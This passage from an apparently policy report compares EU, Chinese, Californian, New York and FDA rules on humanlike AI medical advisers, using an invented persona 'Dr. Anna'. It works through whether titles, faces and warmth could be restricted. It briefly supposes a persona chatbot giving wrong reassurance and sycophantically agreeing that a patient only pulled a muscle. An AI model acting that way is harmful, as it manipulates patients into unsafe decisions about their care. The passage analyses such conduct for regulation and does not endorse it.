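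A false medical title could count as a deceptive technique, and an untreated clot is significant harm. Proving that the title changed a patient's decision would be much harder. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the persona changed the decision of only 5 of the 75 who stayed at home after wrong reassurance, and nobody could identify those five. A regulator could rely on a trial showing that the persona increased the number who stayed at home, but a patient who sued would struggle to prove that she was one of the five.

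The Chinese Measures have a similar ban. Companies must not use emotional manipulation or similar means to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights and interests (quoted in 郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). Another clause forbids "excessively catering to users" (Latham & Watkins' translation), but it concerns emotional dependence and damage to real relationships rather than sycophancy in general. An adviser that agreed with Maria that she had only pulled a muscle would cause neither. Both clauses apply only to services that provide continuing emotional interaction.

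### Overreliance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Under the Act as passed, this requirement would apply from 2 August 2026 to standalone systems, such as those that help judges research the law, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to AI medical devices.

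Article 14 may not achieve much when it applies. It sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong advice, and awareness of the risk is weak protection. The physicians in Pakistan scored worse with partly wrong advice despite their training in evaluating AI output. Article 14 also addresses overseers, such as a hospital's doctors. A patient using Dr. Anna at home is not an overseer in this sense, even though the patient makes the decision.

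In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it lets them review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not "rely primarily on" the recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption discussed automation bias and treated a single specific recommendation as riskier than a list of options. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance to say that it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The test is whether a doctor can check the reasoning, so an adviser with a name and a face could pass where a risk score with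 no explanation could fail. Jones and colleagues' experiment with one-line hints gives this approach some support.

### The rules compared

The last two columns show whether each rule would require changes to Dr. Anna and to the plain Symptom Checker, assuming both advise patients in a place where the rule applies.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Change to Dr. Anna | Change to Symptom Checker |
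|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August 2026 | Notice that she is an AI | Same notice, unless obvious |
| California AB 3030 | In force since January 2025 | Constant notice and a route to a human, if a clinic runs her | Same |
| California AB 489 | In force since January 2026 | Loses "Dr." | None |
| New York S7263 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Owner liable for some advice | Same |
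| China's Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | Probably none for a single consultation | None |
| China's digital human rules | Still a draft in August 2026 | Security assessment, if animated | None |
| China's humanoid robot standard | Plan open for comment | None, unless she has a robot body | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Loses any feature shown to manipulate and harm | Same test |
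| EU AI Act, Article 14 | For medical devices, August 2027 at the earliest | Support for professional overseers | Same |
| FDA guidance | Revised in January 2026 | No exemption, because she advises patients | Same |

AB 489 is the only rule in the table that would certainly remove a persona feature from an ordinary medical chatbot. The rules on manipulation and overreliance come closest to addressing the harm, but they apply in the same way to the two advisers.

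### Whether a restriction can be written

An inspector can check for forbidden titles by searching an app's text and advertisements and by asking the chatbot what it is. One hard case is the Mayo Clinic surgeon's avatar, which has a real doctor's face and voice. The surgical team approved every answer, so a title may not mislead anyone. A lawmaker could allow a title when a named, licensed person has approved the exact words and takes responsibility for them. The exception would no longer apply once the avatar began composing its own replies.

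Faces are also easy to find, but a rule would have to define which ones count. A ban on photographs of people would still allow a lifelike drawing, and a broader ban on anything with eyes and a mouth would cover a smiling cartoon tooth on a dentist's website. Asking users which designs seem humanlike would not easily settle the question, since participants in the SAM experiment did not rate the humanoid robot as more humanlike than the camera lens.

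Warmth has no natural cut-off, so a regulator would need a measure and a limit. Suppose it had people rate each chatbot's warmth from 1 to 7 and banned those averaging above 5. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz experiment, the neutral chatbot scored 4.8 and the warm one 5.7, so the rule would ban only the warm one, but the neutral one would be close to the limit. If individual ratings typically vary by about 1.3 points, a panel of 25 people would wrongly fail the neutral chatbot about 22% of the time. The regulator could pay for a panel of 400, which would almost never do so. Justifying the limit of 5 would be harder, because nobody has shown that advice becomes more dangerous at that point or any other.

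The Chinese legal scholar Hong Yanqing has proposed a test that does not use ratings. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, a dialogue counts as emotional interaction if it meets two of three conditions:

- the AI is actively recognizing the user's emotions;
- what it recognizes affects its output;
- it has a "structured empathetic style".

Hong devised the test to define the scope of the Chinese draft, and it would give odd results if used to limit warmth in medical advice. A chatbot that told every user "I'm so sorry, that sounds worrying" would not be covered, because it would meet only the third condition. A system with no warmth that detected distress and passed the user to a crisis service would meet the first two. The first condition is also hard to check, because a language model can respond to fear in a message without a separate component for recognizing emotions.

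董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the key concepts in the final Measures still need better definitions, and recommend combining a general definition with a list of examples. For AI advice, the list might name features that an inspector can see, leaving warmth to be assessed by testing the model's answers.

A restriction would also have to specify which users it covers. Doctors and nurses follow wrong advice too, so exempting professional users would be hard to justify. The exemption would also be awkward to apply when a hospital offers the same general model to both doctors and patients. A rule based on who sees the model's output would suit that case better than one based on the product.

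A briefly worded ban could easily overlook the exceptions that disabled users need. Blind patients may need a voice, and deaf patients may need an avatar that signs. Sign languages use facial expressions as part of their grammar, so an avatar without a human face could lose part of the message. An exception for features that make advice accessible would cover both cases. However, a company might claim that every charming voice is an accessibility feature, and the regulator would have to ask for a plainer voice that works as well.

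These laws mostly don't cover military AI advisers. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, which would leave out an army's internal tools. A legislature could write persona rules for its own armed forces, but a rule requiring realistic testing with trained operators would also cover targeting systems that have no persona.

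How a law is enforced may matter as much as its wording. Singer and Sheehan contrast China's reliance on regulators and technical standards with California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which lets users sue. Lawsuits work best for harms that a victim can trace to a cause, and a patient can rarely trace a bad decision to a chatbot's friendly tone. A licensing board that finds "Dr." above a chat window can act without showing that anyone was harmed.
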